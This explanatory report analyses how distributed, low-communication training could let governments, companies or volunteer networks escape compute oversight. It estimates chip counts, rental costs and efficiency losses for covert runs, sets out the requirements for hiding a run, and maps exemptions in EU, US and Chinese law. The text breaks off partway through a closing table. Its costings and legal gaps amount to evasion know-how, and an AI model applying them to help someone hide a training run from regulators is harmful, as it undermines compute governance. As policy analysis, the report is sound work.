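# Which actors could use distributed training to escape compute oversight

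## What is distributed training, and which kinds of oversight could it escape?

Distributed training splits one AI training run across chips at several sites, whoever owns those sites. It matters to governments because much of compute oversight, the rules and monitoring that apply to AI chips and training runs, depends on detecting large groups of chips. Developers of the most capable models have usually gathered thousands of chips in one place, and facilities of that size are hard to miss. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, points to power-grid monitoring and satellite imagery as ways of tracking them. If a developer spreads the same run across smaller groups of chips in many places, an authority that watches for large facilities may not detect it.

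### How a training run works

A language model is a set of numbers called parameters, often tens or hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers over many thousands of steps. In each step, the chips run a new batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next word, and calculate the small change to each parameter that would reduce the error. This set of changes is called the gradient, and the software applies it before the next step.

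The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it takes. A standard estimate, which Rahman also uses, is C = 6ND, where C is total compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of word fragments in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion word fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common datacenter chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format typical of training, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so one H100 would need some 500 years for this run. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100.

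So developers use thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to stay synchronized. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, several copies of the model each work on a different slice of the text. The copies must stay identical, so after every step they have to exchange gradients before any of them can continue. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one set of gradients is about 140 gigabytes. Sending it once takes about three seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, which Rahman gives as standard in modern datacenters, and about three hours over a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection. This difference in transfer time is the main reason developers keep chips together. Doing so also lets technicians maintain all the hardware in one place, and chips that share memory recover more easily from breakdowns.

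### Training at several sites

Low-communication training reduces the exchange by having each site train its own copy of the model alone for many steps before sending anything. Each site then sends the difference between its starting and current parameters. The software averages these differences and uses the result to update the shared model, from which every site starts the next round. Rahman traces the idea to Stich's 2019 method, local SGD, and to DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication training"), which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023.

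If the sites take H steps between merges, they communicate H times less often. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an experiment in which 500 steps between merges gave performance similar to ordinary training, although the model had only 150 million parameters, far fewer than leading models. Compressing the messages reduces communication further. Rahman assumes that sites can shrink each message about 150-fold and lose around 1 percent of the value of their compute, a figure based on Covenant-72B, which a volunteer network trained. The three-hour transfer then takes about 75 seconds and happens once every H steps. Later versions of DiLoCo send the parameters in portions while training continues, and the 2026 version tolerates partial hardware failures and a mixture of chip types.

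Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, which makes training less efficient. Rahman models the loss from infrequent merging as an efficiency factor of 1 − α log10(H), where H is the number of steps between merges. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so 50 steps between merges leave about 91 percent of the compute's value. Having many copies usually reduces efficiency more than merging them rarely. Two copies may each find a good solution while the average of the two is a poor one, and in Rahman's simulations this effect alone leaves between 90 and 15 percent of the value. These figures are estimates, because they extrapolate from published experiments to larger runs. Each site also needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model. Otherwise, sites must work in groups, with each site holding some of the layers and passing intermediate results to the others.

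Distributed training methods reduce the bandwidth developers need, but not the number of chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that the new methods change how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need, and that those with the most chips keep their advantage.

The same paper distinguishes two situations that policy debates often treat as one. In the first, one organization coordinates a run across several distant clusters, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Organizations do this mostly to get enough electricity. The largest runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, and projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more, which few locations can supply. In the second, members of a community contribute the hardware and no central body coordinates the work. Kryś and colleagues give the example of INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect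 trained over the internet on machines on different continents. People who build such networks want collectively owned models that can rival those of the big companies.

Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" for the first situation and "decentralised" for the second. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, instead applies "decentralized" to a developer that uses several of its own datacenters. Both situations are distributed training in the broad sense of one run at several sites, and the community kind is a volunteer training network. The difference matters for oversight because a company can be located and held responsible, whereas a network without a coordinator might have nobody to hold responsible. Such a network was still an aspiration in 2025, when, according to Kryś and colleagues, no training protocol had yet become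 fully decentralized.

### Reporting of training runs

Compute appeals to regulators because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Large runs need physical infrastructure, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and anyone with the right records can count operations. The number of operations is also a rough indicator of how capable a model will be. Lawmakers therefore write compute thresholds, which are amounts of training FLOP or cluster sizes above which legal duties begin. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that a threshold serves as a trigger for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

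Two such laws are in force in late 2026. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and companies had another year to comply, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that the rules would become enforceable in August and that the European Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, even though tens of models were about to cross it. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the postponements listed in Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* apply to high-risk AI systems, a separate category.

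California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. It requires transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million. The United States has no federal counterpart, and as of 2 December it still had no comprehensive federal AI legislation (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would use the same threshold but has not become law. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, released an outline of a revised version on 19 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

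Spreading a run over ten sites does not take it below either threshold, because both apply to the compute that went into the model, regardless of where the chips were. It does make a developer who fails to report the run less likely to be noticed. Ansari observes that the EU, US and voluntary British approaches have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

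Kryś and colleagues worry in particular about compute structuring, which means dividing a training run into parts that each stay below a reporting threshold. A customer could place the parts with different cloud companies, so that no company would host a large run. The companies might spot the connection from the volume of data and the internet addresses, but only if they shared information. They would also have less evidence if the parts synchronized rarely, as the sites that trained INTELLECT-1 did, once every 38 minutes.

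### Registration of clusters

A registration rule applies to hardware regardless of how its owner uses it. The main example was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s at peak speed) with networking above 100 gigabits per second, and on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The cluster requirement covered single datacenters, and *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a commentary by the law firm Fenwick, warned that developers who trained across several sites might not trigger it. Some governments are moving toward such rules. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions an announcement by Malaysia's trade minister that datacenters there will have to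 disclose their chip imports and power use.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a far stricter limit, under which nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, the level above which the same proposal bans training altogether. A single unregistered site is therefore not much of a worry, but many such sites training one model together would be. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly to make such combinations difficult, but Rahman, who works at the same institute, argues that recent algorithms have made them feasible anyway.

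Distributed training can escape registration more easily than reporting, because owners have no duty to register sites below the limit. The combined run is the violation, and a list of large clusters would not reveal it.

### Export controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since widened the controls. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 suppliers needed licenses to ship such chips to about 40 countries, and to ship them anywhere to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. For the controls to work, officials have to know where chips end up after the sale, but Ansari notes that the controls themselves provide no way to verify that.

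They also left a gap, because a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a datacenter in a third country. A new rule addressing this took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A supplier now needs a license if it knows a datacenter will give a company from a restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed in US export law. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts that at about 750 H100s.

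The rule limits the combined capacity of "linked data centers". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that these include digitally linked sites that share resources or balance workloads as a unified whole. On paper, then, a customer cannot avoid the limit by renting a little capacity at each of several sites. Whether that holds in practice depends on what suppliers find out about the datacenters' customers, although the law presumes that a supplier knows of a forbidden use if the datacenter refuses to provide the information. The limit is also not especially low, since 750 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed perform about 10^25 operations in a year, which is the EU's threshold.

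With chips that a buyer already holds, distribution can make scattered small lots useful for one large run. It cannot supply the chips.

### Treaty inspection

No treaty limiting training compute exists. Ansari described the international proposals in April 2026 as conceptual or in early negotiation, and this remained true through the autumn. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included the agreement and that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call to create an international AI agency, according to a commentary that PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarized on 30 October. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement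 they propose lacks political will.

Under their draft, governments would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it between 10^22 and 10^24. They would look for chips using supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that one party suspects. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. Distributed training would make the chips harder to find, because small sites give off too little heat and draw too little power to stand out. Rahman therefore expects that enforcement would have to rely on network monitoring and in-person observation. Even if inspectors found one site, they might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger training run.

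How dangerous this is in practice depends on who has both a reason and the means to use distributed training to escape each kind of oversight. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that so few organizations own large numbers of AI chips that a government can simply keep track of them. Someone with a few dozen chips gains little by spreading them out, and a state with many thousands might find it easier to hide an ordinary datacenter on its own territory.

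## What would a large covert training run need?

Whether an actor has the means to train a large model unnoticed depends first on how much hardware the run takes, and for how long. The natural unit is the chip-hour, which is one H100-equivalent working for one hour. The size of the run gives the number of chip-hours:

chip-hours = FLOP / (chip speed × utilization × 3,600)

An H100 has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, the share of that peak that training reaches in practice, it performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, therefore takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. To finish it in 90 days, or 2,160 hours, a developer needs about 3,200 chips.

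The table calculates rental cost at $2.74 per H100-hour. That was the mid-October 2026 level of an index of actual transactions at neoclouds, the companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For electricity, the table uses about 1,000 watts per chip at full load, from *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. Cooling would add to the power use.

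| Training compute | Chip-hours | Chips for 90 days | Rent | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.69 million | 320 | $1.9 million | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 3,200 | $19 million | 3 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 32,000 | $190 million | 32 megawatts |

These are rough figures. The median advertised price in the same week was $3.53, which would raise the middle row to about $24 million. Prices also changed considerably during 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January. In November, Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reported that some customers were renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the H100's generation, at up to twice their original rate. By late November the market had begun to weaken, judging by The Information's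 *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

The technical inputs are uncertain too. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, at 1,979 trillion operations per second according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and some developers now train with 8-bit numbers. But 40 percent utilization may be optimistic, and Epoch AI has used 30 percent for large datacenters. At 30 percent, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 9.3 million chip-hours with 16-bit numbers and 4.7 million with 8-bit numbers.

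### Time, ownership and experiments

A developer with fewer chips can run them for longer. Over a full year, 10^25 FLOP takes only about 800 chips. But a slow run has a cost, because a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and a bigger budget may finish first. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth doing:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At current rates (1.37-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold a year, or 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25 as continuous rates), T is about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed all three, as Rahman assumes for his scenarios, T would be about two years. A covert developer must also consider that a longer run gives whistleblowers and inspectors more time, while a shorter one needs more chips and so more or larger sites. The 90 days in the table are a convention,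 and an actor that can stay hidden for a year needs only a quarter as many chips as for a 90-day run.

Renting chips is also the cheapest way to do a single run. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, so 3,200 of them would cost about $109 million. Rahman's cost model roughly doubles the price of the chips to cover servers and networking, which brings the total to about $220 million, more than ten times the rent for 90 days. Even with free electricity, an owner would have to use the hardware for almost three years before buying became cheaper than renting, though the owner would keep the chips for later runs. The drawback of renting for a covert run is that the supplier knows who is paying.

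A covert developer would also need compute for more than the final training run. According to a March 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for a minority of the compute that companies spend on research and development. The rest includes experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas calls these essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run. If the same proportion held for a covert developer, its compute budget would be at least twice the figure in the table. A developer that follows published methods could probably run fewer experiments, though nobody seems to have measured how many fewer.

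### Known models at each level

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, more than three times the 10^24 limit in the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at a reported 3.8 × 10^25, are above the EU's threshold of 10^25. GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, is below California's threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10^26, in February 2025. Extrapolating from its data on notable models, the group expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

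The largest published estimate of training compute is Epoch AI's for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By the conversion used here, a run of that size needs about 350 million chip-hours, or about 160,000 chips for 90 days, and would cost $950 million to rent. Larger runs may well have taken place since, because companies rarely disclose their training compute and the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) began collecting forecasts in September 2025 on whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027.

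Some of these estimates are little better than informed guesses. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP to train, based on Anthropic's comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. That range covers almost the entire gap between the European and Californian thresholds. Outside analysts could hardly be more precise about a model whose developer hides it than they are about a well-known commercial one.

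A training run of 10^25 FLOP is small by industry standards. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest datacenter of late 2025 could have completed more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world's stock of AI compute at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents and the largest single sites at about 300,000. The 3,200 chips in the middle row of the table are roughly one in 5,000 of that stock, and 32,000 chips are about one in 500. An authority could account for 99 percent of all AI chips and still miss enough for a run at any of the three thresholds, if one actor controlled the missing chips.

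### The extra cost of splitting a run

All these figures are for colocated compute, meaning chips in one facility with very fast links between them. A developer who spreads the chips out needs more of them to get the same result.

Part of the loss comes from drift between copies of the model, which gets worse as the number of copies grows. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one copy to eight had the same effect on the model as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute as a colocated one, though Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation.

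Memory is a separate problem. For any given amount of compute, a certain combination of model size and amount of text gives the strongest model, and a small site may not have enough memory for a model of that size. The developer then trains a smaller model on more text, which uses the same FLOP but gives a weaker model. Some shift toward smaller models is harmless, since they cost less to run and companies often choose them for that reason. But far from the best combination, much of the extra training is wasted. Splitting one large model among several sites avoids this but adds traffic over slow connections.

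The developer would also have to run many sites at once, each with electricity, cooling, an internet connection and somebody to repair it. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would have about 140 failures. A few technicians can handle that in a single building, but with dozens of sites, someone has to travel to each fault or live nearby, and every additional employee or landlord might reveal the project. The failures need not stop the training, but the developer still has to replace the broken chips or do without them.

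Rahman estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP over ordinary internet connections costs about three times as much in hardware as the same run in one place. The estimate comes from a simulation that he fitted to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extended to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. He expects that the thresholds can still be reached despite the uncertainty, and thinks most of his extrapolations err on the pessimistic side. But nobody has carried out a distributed run of 10^25 FLOP over the public internet.

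If the estimate is about right, a developer would need nearly 10,000 chips to spread a 90-day run over many small sites, compared with 3,200 in one building. The increase is much smaller for a developer with a few large sites and fast links between them. Those who can afford such sites are mostly companies and states, so the actors with the fewest chips would face the largest proportional increase.

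### What a fixed amount of compute buys

The thresholds are fixed amounts of FLOP, but the same amount trains a more capable model each year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, with GPT-3, from 2020. The two took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A comparison like this suggests that the compute requirement fell by a factor of two to five every year.

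Other estimates of the yearly fall in required compute range from 2-fold to 60-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses what appears to be the same study, which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the requirement halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of 3 to 4, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman also works, looks at how quickly later models match a given score with less compute. It finds a 60-fold fall a year if the capability levels are weighted by judgment. The Epoch AI essay's best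 guess is 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

Which of these is right matters a great deal to a covert developer. The next table shows how many chips the developer would need for 90 days to match a model that takes 3,200 chips today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1,100 chips | 360 chips |
| 10-fold | 320 chips | 32 chips |
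| 60-fold | 54 chips | 1 chip |

The estimates disagree because the data are thin. An analyst needs each model's training compute, its release date and a score that is comparable across years. Companies don't disclose training compute, and tests become less informative as models approach full marks. With so few data points, a single pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that would mean training efficiency improves 5^12-fold a year, or more than 200 million-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against reading the data this way. It also measured how much capability rose at a fixed compute budget, which is more directly relevant to a compute threshold, and found yearly gains from 0.1 to 1.6 points on its own scale, with a median around 0.4.

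Small runs may also benefit less from new methods than the averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If this pattern continues, someone who stays at 10^24 FLOP gains less from new methods than a company at 10^26. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions for large models rest on extrapolation over five orders of magnitude.

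*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favored large runs, but suggests this may be because researchers had more and more compute to work with. Under a lasting limit, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. A strict treaty could therefore encourage research that undermines it.

Better data, including text that stronger models write to train weaker ones, may also explain much of the progress. A covert developer could benefit from this without inventing anything, and one that starts from an open-weight model avoids most of the initial training. So it seems safest to treat the first table as an upper bound that falls every year, at a rate nobody knows to within a factor of ten. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments would therefore have to keep lowering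 a threshold. He adds that control through compute would probably become infeasible if progress continued until a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Five requirements

An actor needs five things for a large covert run: money, chips, skilled staff, secrecy and protection from law enforcement.

A training run at the EU's threshold at a single site would cost about $20 million with rented chips, or over $200 million if the chips were bought at the H100's original price. Distributing the run over small sites might triple either sum. Experiments and salaries would add substantially to the total. At the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found a breakdown, chips and computing time make up only 54 to 62 percent of all spending.

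Chips have a separate entry because actors with enough money can't always get them. Export controls exclude some rich buyers, and most large AI companies say they want more chips than they can get. The relevant measure is how many chips, owned or rented, an actor can keep on one job for months.

Staff may be harder to obtain than the figures suggest. For example, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in method. Barnett notes that few researchers can advance the state of the art, and that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret program without anyone noticing. Repeating published work takes less talent, but it still requires people who can keep thousands of chips working together and collect the training text.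 At 10^26 FLOP, that text runs to tens of trillions of word fragments, more than anyone has so far gathered from the open web.

Secrecy is the only requirement that distribution might make easier to meet. Each site is less conspicuous, but the developer needs more chips, more sites and more people who know something about the run. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the actor has to hide from, since informers and financial investigators may find a large, scattered organization easier to expose.

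An actor's protection from law enforcement determines what happens if its training run is discovered. A government can refuse to let foreign inspectors in and will not raid its own laboratory. A company has offices, bank accounts and executives within reach of a court, and a criminal group can lose its hardware on the day the police find it. Actors with strong protection need less secrecy because they can survive being found out, though they may face sanctions. Others have to keep every site hidden for the whole run.

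## Whose AI training do current rules leave out?

A government that trains a model for its own armed forces or intelligence services rarely has to tell a civilian regulator. The main AI laws in Europe, the United States and China either exempt this work or don't cover it. A state therefore doesn't need to split a training run across sites to get around its own rules. If it did split one, it would be to avoid scrutiny from rival governments or treaty inspectors. Some companies, researchers and informal collectives also fall outside the rules, though the gaps are narrower for them.

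### Training by governments

Article 2(3) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) says that the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity they entrust with the work. It also excludes "AI systems" that are sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The Act's military exclusion may not cover general-purpose models, because it mentions only "AI systems". The Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, from a system, which is the product that uses it. Article 2(1) lists the two separately, and the exclusions for research cover "AI systems or AI models". The duties that begin at 10^25 FLOP apply to models, so on a strict reading, a military language model would still be subject to them.

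This reading probably wouldn't affect a defence ministry that trains a model for itself. The clause on national security powers is not limited to systems, and the model duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market, which the ministry doesn't do. Some doubt remains because *Recital 97*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". But a recital can't create a duty that isn't in the articles. Civilian ministries have no such exemption. The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so a civilian ministry that released a large model commercially would have the same duties as a company.

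The Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in September 2024, is a human rights treaty without compute thresholds. Article 3 excludes national defence. Governments also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although they must still respect international law and democratic institutions in doing so. The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It needs five ratifications to take effect, and by September 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio.hu's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

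In the United States, no federal law limits training runs or requires developers to report them, so federal agencies need no exemption. The reporting requirement in President Biden's revoked order applied to companies. White House policy governs agencies' own AI, mainly through a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum sets conditions for how agencies use AI but has no compute threshold. It also excludes national security systems, the legal term for government systems used in intelligence work, military command and weapons.

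State laws can't fill this gap. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to persons, which it defines as individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, also applies to "a person" but does not define the word. The definition hardly matters for federal agencies, because the US Constitution prevents states from regulating federal operations unless Congress clearly allows it. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not require Army bases to obtain state air-pollution permits. Congress changed the law the following year to require federal sites to obtain them, and it could likewise make federal agencies follow state AI laws.

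China's main rules on language models, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Providers must meet standards for training data, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures do not cover companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public, so a military laboratory or a company that trained a model only for the army would not need a special exemption.

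### Contractors, dual-use models and commercial cloud

Governments often buy AI instead of building it. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The exemptions are less certain to apply when a private company does the training.

Suppose a company trains a model solely for a European defence ministry. If the ministry puts its own name on the model, it is the provider and is probably exempt. If the company sells the model under its own name, it may have placed a model on the market, and then it matters that the military exclusion omits the word "models". The company could argue that the member state had entrusted it with a national security task, but EU case law casts some doubt on this argument. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied to telecom companies that had to store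 customer data, even though governments wanted the data for national security. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, raises the possibility that a future ruling will bring the AI Act's exemption into line with this case law.

It is clearer how the rules apply to American contractors. States may apply laws to federal contractors as long as the laws don't single them out, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to all large developers. A contractor that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP for the Pentagon would therefore come under either law. Delivering the model would normally count as deployment, so the contractor would have to publish a transparency report, although both laws allow it to redact whatever national security requires. But SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract, so a secrecy clause might override the duty to publish.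 The RAISE Act has no such provision, but federal law could still override it.

SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. This narrows the risks a contractor must assess but does not exempt the contractor from the law.

Under Recital 24, the AI Act covers dual-use systems, which are sold for both military and civilian purposes, so a developer that sells one model to everybody has the usual duties. The Act also covers a military system that someone later uses for civilian or police work, but an army's military use of a civilian system is exempt. A model can also start as a purely military project and reach the public years later, and regulators might hear nothing about it until then. The Verfassungsblog essay notes that the line between exempt and covered work isn't always clear, because national security is exempt and ordinary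 public security is not. An interior ministry that uses one model against both foreign spies and organized crime would be doing both kinds of work.

In the third case, the armed forces train a model themselves on a commercial cloud. Since 2022 the Pentagon has been able to buy computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. The military is then the developer and remains exempt, and neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires the cloud company to report its customer's training run. The cluster rule in President Biden's order would have required the cloud company to report the location and capacity of a large enough cluster, even if the Army rented all of it. Officials would have known about the chips but not how the Army was using them.

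### Oversight inside governments

Exempt programs still have overseers. In the United States, these include inspectors general, who investigate waste and lawbreaking within their departments, and congressional committees, which control funding. Both have access to classified programs, within limits. To protect national security, the defense secretary can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general, but must inform Congress. For the most secret military programs, the secretary can restrict reports to the chair and the senior opposition member of each defense committee.

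These overseers also depend on the people they oversee for their jobs. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

The National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records shows that classified review can fail to stop a program that has no legal basis. A secret court approved the program from 2006, and congressional committees received briefings on it. In 2009 the court found violations and tightened the rules for a time, but it let the program continue. The public learned of the program only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized it.

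A large training run would be even harder for such bodies to challenge, because no American law restricts how much compute an agency may use. An inspector general could still ask whether the agency had spent the money properly, and a committee could still cut the budget. In China, the armed forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, so any review takes place inside the Party. Distributed training would do little to help an agency hide a project from its own legislature, because classification already restricts who knows about the project.

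### Small companies, researchers and collectives

The AI Act's duties for large models don't depend on the developer's revenue, but two American state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, place most of their duties on "large frontier developers". These are developers above the compute threshold that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Developers above the threshold with less revenue must still publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents, but the civil penalties in both laws apply only to large developers.

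Few companies with so little revenue can pay for a run of that size, since renting the chips alone would cost about $190 million. The exceptions are startups with rich investors, which could afford the run and still count as small. Safe Superintelligence, for example, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies to a company that trains a very large model and keeps it in-house. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the Act does not cover research and development before a model's release. A recital in the Act's preamble also exempts a company's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic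 risk should always be covered. SB 53 is clearer, because it covers developers as soon as they start training such a model. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Universities benefit from research exemptions in the EU and New York. New York's RAISE Act excludes academic research at accredited colleges in the state, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium that the state helps fund. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California has no equivalent. These exemptions matter little while academic training runs stay far below the thresholds, but they would matter more if a university pooled its chips with others or a company placed its research with a university to avoid reporting.

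When a volunteer network trains a model, it can be unclear who the developer is. The AI Act applies to a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", and an informal group might or might not be a "body". Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 suggest that the coordinator of a joint project will usually be its provider, but a volunteer network may have no coordinator. The New York definition is broader and includes any "group of persons acting in concert", so it would cover a network without a legal form if its members trained a large enough model partly in New York. But the network would probably have no revenue, so the state could not fine it under the act.

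The table assumes that the training run exceeds each law's compute threshold, if the law has one, and that the developer is within the law's territory. "No fines" means that the law's duties apply but its civil penalties do not.

| Who trains the model | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | China, 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces or intelligence agency, on its own or rented chips | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
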